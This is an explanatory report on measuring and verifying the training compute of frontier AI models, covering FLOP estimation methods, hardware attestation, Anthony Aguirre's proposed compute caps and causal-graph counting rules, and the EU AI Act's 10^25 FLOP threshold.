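# Tracking the Computation Behind Frontier AI Models: Thresholds, Measurement and Proof by Hardware

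## What is counted and how a count can be proved

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer sets these parameters by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic. For weeks or months, it repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. For the largest models, both training and inference happen in data centres on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU.

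A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce it. Several governments have set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which legal duties apply to a model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

Computation is not harmful in itself, but it is easier to measure than the alternatives, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons why it makes a good first filter. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts and knows it before release, but can test what a model can do only once the model exists. Computation costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. An outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can also check some of the figure without seeing the model. *Verification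 of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw power, and that few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

Heim and Koessler also concede that computation is a crude proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless, while some trained with little may be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They would therefore use a threshold to select models for closer study, then choose safeguards based on what that study finds. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 per year since 2010.

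### The unit

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. People often confuse the two, but a threshold in FLOP applies to a finished piece of work, while a threshold in FLOP/s applies to a machine, whatever it is used for. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

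Counting FLOP requires a convention. Most of the work in a model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum, which chips do in a single instruction. Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, the method notes for its database, counts the multiplication and addition as two FLOP, as chipmakers do when they advertise speed. Some measuring software counts them as one, so anyone who assumes its figures follow Epoch's convention will be off by a factor of two.

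Chips can store each number at a precision of 16 bits or 8, and the lower precision typically doubles the speed. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines for model providers, says to count every operation equally regardless of precision. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore reach a threshold in roughly half the time on the same chips, although the count for a given model and dataset stays the same.

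### Two ways to estimate a total

In practice nobody tallies 10^25 operations one at a time. There are two standard estimates, and the Commission accepts either. One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It falls well short of 100% because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider range of 20–60%.

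Take an H100, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and suppose 40% utilisation. It then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip gets through about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 290,000 chip-days: 10,000 chips for 29 days, or 1,000 chips for the better part of a year. The answer leans heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 20% the same 10,000 chips would need 58 days, and at 60% only 19. (For a sense of scale, Erben and colleagues note that xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At 40%, that many chips would pass 10^25 in about three days.)

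The other estimate ignores the chips and starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out what to change. For every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can repeat the process for the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the whole forward pass. The backward pass therefore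 takes about four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. Adjusting the parameters adds very little, since developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold of 10^25. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

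The shortcut has exceptions. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and only those belong in the formula. Very long texts add computation that the parameter count doesn't reflect, because the model relates each token to the others in the text. Convolutional image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so a model with few parameters can still need a lot of arithmetic.

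According to Erben and colleagues, the two estimates are usually close and differ by at most a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model whenever it can, because the hardware method often requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. They probably disagree because Epoch AI works mostly from published papers, while a regulator can demand the logs.

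The hardware method, however, can't separate one kind of computation from another. Developers often have chips discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The hardware method counts these extra operations, although the Commission says that providers need not. A regulator who wants to exclude particular kinds of work has to examine the training process itself, because the number of chips doesn't show what they computed.

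The two estimates are often not independent checks on each other. Utilisation is usually calculated as six times the number of parameters times the tokens processed per second, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. When this figure is put into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving six times parameters times tokens. A developer who reports utilisation this way has therefore supplied the same estimate twice.

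The hardware can still expose a false report if someone else establishes how many chips ran and for how long. Dividing the claimed total by the computation those chips could have done at full speed gives an implied utilisation. A figure of 5% would mean that the run was remarkably inefficient or that the chips were also doing other work. However, honest runs range from 20% to 60%, so this test would miss a fairly large misstatement.

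The Commission expects providers, who can see their own records, to estimate compute to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates have much wider margins of error. Epoch AI gives its best-documented entries a margin of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4, a factor of about 31.

### How a chip can vouch for itself

An inspector may want to know what a chip in a distant data centre is running when the chip's owner has a reason to lie. The owner is called the prover and the inspector the verifier. Since the verifier can't rely on the prover's word, the standard solution in computer security is remote attestation, which needs only a few components.

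A hash is a short string of digits, calculated from a file, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good modern scheme, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a message, the signer's device combines the message's hash with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but can't use that key to forge a new one. According to the American federal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), a signature lets the recipient detect any change to the message, confirm who signed it, and show a third party that the signature is genuine.

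With these in hand, the exchange between chip and verifier could run as follows.

1. At the factory, the chipmaker places a private key inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, a small program that nobody can alter calculates the hash of the next piece of software before letting it run. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up.
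3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a message, signs it with the private key and sends it back.
5. The verifier checks the chipmaker's certificate and the chip's signature, makes sure the random number is the one just sent (otherwise the owner could replay an old message), and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the reference description from the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It adds one more role, a party that may receive the verifier's verdict and act on it, such as a bank deciding whether to do business with a machine. In the cases that follow, this party would often be a regulator.

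The unalterable start-up program and the hidden key make up the chip's root of trust. *Roots of Trust*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes such components as "inherently trusted". Nothing beneath them can check them, and if one is faulty, every check built on it may be worthless. Attestation therefore lets a verifier stop trusting the chip's owner only by relying on the manufacturer's claim that the root is sound.

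The signed message could also include the number of operations the chip has performed since its last report. A valid signature would show that this chip signed that number and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the number is right. Its accuracy would depend on the counter that produced it. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues mention a common security component, the Trusted Platform Module, that gathers no information itself and depends on another part to feed it values.

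Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but that Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. He says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development.

Even a perfect counter covers only one chip. An owner with 20,000 chips could submit accurate, correctly signed reports from 10,000 of them and none from the rest. Every report would pass every check, but the total would omit the computation done on the other 10,000 chips.

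### What counts, who reports, and what backs the report

A reported total can therefore go wrong in quite different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A model's total computation depends on which stages of its development are counted. Developers usually begin with one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine the model with further rounds of training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later rounds usually added only about 1% at the time. The European Union's AI Act also counts the later rounds and the work of generating artificial training data. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that computation has no generally accepted accounting standard, whereas companies keep their financial books by common rules. Better cryptography would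 not solve this problem, because a chip can sign a total even if nobody has agreed what it should include.

Different parties can report different things about a run. The developer knows the model and the data. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many the customer used, for how long and with how much power, and Ansari considers these billing records usable for monitoring today. But each company's records cover only its own business, so no cloud company has a complete record of a run that a developer splits between two providers or does on its own chips.

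A developer's report may be backed only by its word and the threat of a fine, by logs that an auditor can inspect, or by a signed statement generated by the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks, but governments have so far relied on it. Ansari looked at the European Union, the United States and Britain in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every run it should have.

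## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to report total computation

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments define which operations count towards a model's total computation and require developers to report that total. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. His larger aim is to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans, while superintelligence would go far beyond that. He wants to prevent both largely by limiting computation, which requires a way to count it.

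### What developers would report

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, first proposes a technical standard for counting the total FLOP used in training and running a model, and for measuring the speed in FLOP/s at which the model runs. NIST would write the standard for the United States, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEEE would follow. Countries that host large-scale training would then require developers to report both figures to a regulator for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly the combined top speed of 1,000 H100s).

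At first, developers would submit documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. The standard of proof would then rise in stages, until every model output carried a cryptographically signed statement of its total FLOP and its FLOP/s. That last stage depends on chips that can measure their own computation and sign the measurements. Aguirre also proposes that developers estimate the energy used and money spent to produce each output.

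Governments would use the figures to enforce two caps. The total computation used to produce any output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. In March 2025 Aguirre said that 10^27 FLOP was more than the total for any existing model, and he allows that a larger or smaller number might be better.

The figures would also affect who pays for accidents. Under the rules in the essay's *Appendixes*, the developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, meaning liable whether or not anyone proved carelessness. A "safe harbour" would restore ordinary, fault-based liability for models at no more than a tenth of the caps, or 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Developers would need only credible estimates of the two figures to claim it. Developers of larger models could still seek an exemption by showing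 that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe.

Aguirre suggests that the United States government begin by telling companies to hold off on any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would set up a registry of runs above 10^25 FLOP and place requirements on chipmakers. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. The hardware's holder would report its total computation to the registry. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive reports directly from the hardware and could lower or raise the caps.

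Aguirre's proposal goes well beyond what Heim and Koessler had in mind for a threshold. When a threshold only selects models for closer study, a wrong count wastes a regulator's time or lets a model skip an evaluation, but under Aguirre's caps the count alone can make a model illegal. Suppose a developer has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP and can estimate the figure to within 30%, the accuracy the European Commission expects. Its honest estimate could fall between 5.6 × 10^26 and 1.04 × 10^27, and the top of that range is over the cap.

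Aguirre chooses a hard limit anyway, because a ban needs a line that inspectors can check and people don't agree on where artificial general intelligence begins. He argues that auditors can count computation "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". His proposal therefore depends heavily on the counting rules he offers.

### Tracing the computation behind an output

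Aguirre's definitions start from a single output, such as a paragraph from a chatbot. What he calls the paragraph's compute causal graph includes every calculation whose result, if different, might have changed the paragraph. One builds the graph by working backwards from the paragraph.

1. The graph includes the inference that produced the paragraph, along with any computing that went into the chatbot's input.
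2. It includes the chatbot's training, since other parameters would have given other words, and the preparation of the training data.
3. If another AI model produced part of the input or the training data, the graph includes that model's inference and training as well. The same goes for any model behind that one, and so on.
4. The search stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the material.

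In doubtful cases, a calculation counts toward the total unless the developer has a clear reason to think that it had no effect on the output.

Aguirre then defines three quantities. Training Compute is the sum of everything in the causal graph of a neural network, which is broader than the usual meaning of the term. Output Compute is the same sum for a single output. It includes the Training Compute of every network that contributed, plus the computation spent producing the output itself. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation a system needs for its next output, divided by the time between that output and the previous one. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre takes this rate to be about the speed of the cluster it runs on.

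For an ordinary reply, almost all of the Output Compute comes from training. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model's Training Compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the reply adds a negligible amount to the total.

A system running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If it spent that time on one long project, with each output feeding into the next and no significant human change along the way, its last outputs would reach the total cap however little computation went into training. It isn't clear that Aguirre intends this, because in the chapter he applies the cap to the computation behind any output, but in the appendixes he describes it as a limit on training.

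When a developer trains a single network on human-made data, its Training Compute is the figure that developers already report. For a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further on new data), the figure includes the original model's total plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the new data. If a developer trains several models and discards many of these "trials" based on human judgment, the compute used for the discarded ones doesn't count towards the total for the model it keeps.

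### A teacher and its student

The definitions make the most difference in distillation, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, 10^24 to generate training text with it, and 2 × 10^24 to train a student on that text. The developer also uses 10^25 FLOP on other versions of the student, which its engineers look at and reject.

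| Step | FLOP | In the student's total under Aguirre's rule? | In the total if only the final run counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Generating the synthetic text | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Training the student | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded trials | 10^25 | No | No |
| **Student's total** | | **4.3 × 10^25** | **2 × 10^24** |

The two totals differ by a factor of more than 20. If only the final run counts, the student model's total is a fifth of the 10^25 reporting threshold, and the developer does not have to report it. Under Aguirre's rule, the total is more than four times the threshold.

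There is a good argument for counting the computation used to train the teacher model. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities, although its training took only 3% as much computation. Anyone who counted only the student's training computation would badly underestimate what it could do. Meta has also used this method with much larger models, distilling the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a bigger model called Behemoth.

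Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of computation. Epoch AI puts the amount for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of the pre-training computation budget, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI also points to reward models, which score another model's answers to help train it. Building a reward model can require generating millions of answers, and regulators' counts usually omit this computation. Aguirre's graph would include it, since different scores would have led to different parameters.

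### Narrower ways to count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its own guidance on measuring training compute in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. Aguirre says this guidance is less precise than his proposal and leaves out more computation.

One difference between Aguirre's proposal and the Frontier Model Forum's approach is whether to count recalculated intermediate results. The Forum leaves them out because recalculation doesn't make the model more capable. They belong in the graph under Aguirre's test because an error in a recalculated number would change the parameters. Recalculating an entire forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, which adds a third to the total.

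The Forum also counts computation for each model, whereas Aguirre counts it for each output. If a developer combines several models and trains them further as one, the Forum adds up all their computation. If the models only work side by side, as a chatbot and a separate safety filter do, it counts each one separately. Suppose four such models, each with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, jointly produce an answer. Under the Forum's approach, each model is well below the cap of 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule, the answer exceeds the cap because the models' combined computation is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

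The brief has no specific rule for distillation. A teacher and student that never trained together would presumably count as separate models, which would put the student in the example at 2 × 10^24. The Forum would also accept approximations that change a total by less than 5%. If several variants of one underlying model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each six-month period.

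Erben and colleagues borrow much of this guidance but add a test for unclear cases. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Aguirre's graph would include both the self-play and the training.

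The disagreement is about whether to count the teacher's computation. Erben and colleagues would leave out the teacher's training. If the teacher writes ordinary text that other models could also learn from, they would also leave out the computation used to write it, so the total for the student in the example would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher guides its student more closely, by supplying a probability for every possible next token, they would count the teacher's inference. If that inference took the same 10^24 FLOP, the student's total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

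They have several reasons. A developer can store synthetic text, sell it and use it for many models, just like text by human authors. A company that makes such data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys it. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their training compute. A developer may generate a hundred answers or only ten for each one it keeps, so the finished dataset gives little indication of how much computation went into it.

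The last of these objections seems the weakest. A developer that generates its own data has logs of the hardware it used, and the logs cover rejected answers as well as good ones. When software does the filtering, the rejected answers count under Aguirre's test, because a different result might have led the software to keep them. The objection about undisclosed models is much harder to answer.

### Testing the causal graph

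Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), warn that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes that can undermine the law. They propose seven principles for writing a standard, meant to reduce opportunities for gaming the count, avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and make the rules work consistently across companies and countries.

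Aguirre's graph resists some kinds of gaming. If only the final training run counted, a developer could train an enormous model, keep it private and release only a student model trained on its outputs. If each model were counted separately, a developer could split one system into several models that never train together. Neither method works if the total includes all the computation that shaped the output.

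The same breadth could discourage developers from using safety filters. A filter that screens a chatbot's answers can change what the user sees, so the computation used to train and run it counts towards Output Compute. A developer just over the cap could get back under it by removing the filter. Filters are usually small next to the model they screen, so this would matter only close to the cap. Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise against exempting safety work, because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and regulators would struggle to tell safety work from capability work.

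A teacher's computation is counted again for every student. Suppose the developer in the example makes ten students, each with its own synthetic text and final run. The work takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP in all, apart from discarded trials, but the ten reports add up to 4.3 × 10^26, about six times as much. This is harmless if a regulator wants to know how much computation went into each student. But it would badly mislead an inspector who added up the reports to check whether they accounted for all the computation a data centre had done. The inspector would need a separate record that listed each job only once.

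The proposal adds as much of a teacher's computation to a small student's total as to a large one's. A university group that used 10^20 FLOP to train a small model on text from the teacher above would have to report more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the model would almost certainly be less capable than its teacher. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to measure how much of a teacher's computation contributes to a student's ability, so it would be hard to calculate a fairer share to count.

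Ordinary web pages are an extreme case. Chatbots now write some of them, and a different calculation inside the chatbot would have produced a different page. Unless a person has significantly changed the text, the chatbot's whole Training Compute therefore counts toward the total of any model trained on the page. Text from five chatbots of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would add 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the total for a hobbyist's model. Aguirre surely doesn't want that, but his definition has no minimum below which an earlier model stops counting. The minimum would have to depend on how much of the training data came from each earlier model, because a chatbot's own computation is enormous even if it contributed only one sentence.

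The biggest gap is probably that it is unclear what counts as a "significant" human change. In the teacher-student example, people might correct the teacher's text before the student learns from it. If the corrections are significant, the teacher's computation no longer counts and the student's total falls from 4.3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^24. If they are too light, the total stays the same. A developer with a lot at stake would hire people to edit just enough to qualify, and two honest developers could easily disagree about which corrections are significant.

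For some open-weight models, only the original company knows how much computation went into them and which other models supplied the data. Anyone can download and fine-tune such a model, but they can't work out this history from its parameters. They need the original model's total to report their own. An outside estimate may be the best they can find, and Epoch AI gives even its best-documented estimates a margin of a factor of three either way. A range is workable for good-faith reporting but not for signed totals, at least for models trained before chips could sign records of their computation.

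Attaching a signed total to every output would help with future models, because a student model's developer could add the teacher's total to the student's. But the total would have to stay with the text, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into a web page.

Leaving out discarded trials benefits a developer that finds a dangerous flaw halfway through a run, because it can start again without adding the failed run to the new model's total. But the exclusion also rewards brute-force search. A developer could train 20 candidates with 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best and report only 5 × 10^26. It would have used 10^28 FLOP in total, ten times the cap, and gotten a better model by choosing among the 20.

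The Frontier Model Forum justifies the exclusion by saying that information from discarded branches isn't explicitly included in the final model. Aguirre's version is narrower because it applies only when a human does the discarding. In the teacher-student example, the student's total would be 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP if an engineer chose the winner from the versions' scores, but 5.3 × 10^25 if software made the same choice from the same scores, because the rejected versions' 10^25 FLOP would then count. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to have a person make the choice, whether or not that person adds anything.

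### The drawbacks Aguirre concedes

Aguirre calls a limit on computation a somewhat blunt tool, since computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks the limit would be unlikely to prevent an artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were set quite low, so he adds liability and licensing. He also expects protests about privacy and surveillance, and grants that within a country the system would look a lot like nationalising computation.

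Cheaper hardware would make the caps harder to maintain. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of reaching a given performance fell by about 30% a year. As chips get faster, a fixed limit in FLOP/s applies to ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips. Regulators would then have to watch far more owners than the handful of large companies that make the plan look practical today.

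Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they could let developers train a dangerous model with less computation than the cap allows. The same study found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre says that if this held for the most capable AI systems, a limit on computation wouldn't be useful for very long. Five years at that rate would cut the requirement almost a hundredfold, so a developer could match a 10^27 model with about 10^25 FLOP, the level at which reporting begins. To offset these gains, the agency would have to lower the cap by 60% every year, which would subject more developers to it each time. Aguirre accepts that the amount of computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate AI by its risks or its capabilities.

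## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union already imposes legal duties based on a count of operations, though the consequences are much milder than those of Aguirre's caps. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP remains legal, but the law presumes that it is among the most capable models. Its provider must test it, protect it and report serious incidents unless the European Commission accepts that the presumption is wrong.

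### The presumption and the duties behind it

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models.

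Article 51 creates a smaller class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could therefore do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse. Open-source models in this class lose their exemptions.

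The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of the method. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

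A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of the duties rather than grounds for exemption. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

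The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

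### Where the number came from

The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that the threshold caught OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line ran just below the best-known model of the day. (Given that estimate's very wide margin, an outsider could not have been certain that GPT-4 was above the line at all.)

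The threshold therefore reflects where the frontier was in 2023, not a finding that models become dangerous at that point. Few companies could afford to reach it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, puts the cost at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with that much computation.

That protection for small firms weakens as chips improve. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a developer rented the chips for $2 an hour, the final run would cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Training at 8 bits could roughly halve the cost of the run.

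### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from another model's parameters, must include the computation used to train those models.

The computation used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes the computation for data the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, on the grounds that a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data.

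Providers may leave out several other kinds of work:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to break its safeguards
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments
- training the teacher in distillation
- training reward models
- recalculating intermediate results

(All this concerns the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 guideline, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates.)

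In the teacher-student example, the teacher took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generating its text took 10^24, training the student took 2 × 10^24, and rejected versions took 10^25. The teacher is at four times the threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission. The student's total depends on how the developer made the student.

| How the developer makes the student | What counts | Student's total in FLOP |
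|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on private text from the teacher | Student's training and the text | 3 × 10^24 |
| From scratch, on the same text after publishing it | Student's training | 2 × 10^24 |
| Starting from some of the teacher's own parameters | Student's training, the text and the teacher's training | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| From scratch on private text, if rejected versions count | Student's training, the text and the rejected versions | 1.3 × 10^25 |

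A student model is well over the threshold if it copies part of the teacher's network but well under it if it learns from the teacher's text, even if the two students turn out equally capable. Aguirre's rule would put both at 4.3 × 10^25 operations. Publishing the text lowers the second student's total further, but it also gives the text to the developer's competitors.

The rejected versions are the hardest part to classify. The Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by people probably covers them, since engineers looked at the versions and discarded them. But the Commission's own example counts 90 rejected samples because the developer needed them to find the best ten, and a developer may need rejected models for the same reason. If the rejected versions count, the student model's total exceeds 10^25 operations. The guidelines don't settle the question, so a provider would do well to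 ask before leaving them out.

The student's own total may be irrelevant, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model. It mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. If the teacher's developer also makes the student, the Commission could arguably treat the student as a later stage of the teacher, with the same duties. A different company that trained a student on the teacher's text would have a separate model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

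### Estimating before the run

Providers allocate chips long before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before pre-training begins. If the estimate reaches 10^25 operations, the two-week notification period starts then, possibly months before the model exists. If it doesn't, the provider must track computation during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later rounds of training can push the total past the threshold.

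Providers may use either of the two standard estimates or any other method, as long as they judge the result to be within the 30% margin and document their assumptions. The Commission's worked examples cover eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and give totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct except for the rounding of the last digit in two of the examples.

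The 30% margin matters most near the threshold. A provider whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify on that figure alone, although the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The permitted error is also too large to justify two significant figures, since an estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. This imprecision is tolerable because the threshold only starts a process that the provider can contest, but a developer with a reason to stay below the threshold can choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

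### Changing someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission didn't want each of them to become a provider, so it set an indicative limit. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The modifier needs to document only its changes. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that few modifications exceeded the limit.

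A company fine-tuning the teacher from the example could use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it became a provider. But developers often keep their totals secret. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's total and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. So if the teacher's developer kept its total secret, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the teacher could take on a provider's duties that it would avoid if it knew the total.

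There also seems to be a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The model's total is then 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never reached 10^25. The second used slightly less than a third of the original amount, so it isn't a provider under the indicative limit. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of it.

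### Where to draw the line, and when to move it

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In June 2025 it counted just over 30 above 10^25, from 12 developers. Raising a threshold a hundredfold thus spares most developers, but it leaves regulators no automatic reason to examine the models in between, some of which may be dangerous because of better algorithms or data. The Commission faced the same choice with its lower guideline, and raised the figure it had first proposed after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects that the Act wasn't meant to cover.

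A fixed threshold catches more models each year as computation becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Kumar and Manning give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They projected how much computation would go into training AI models each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

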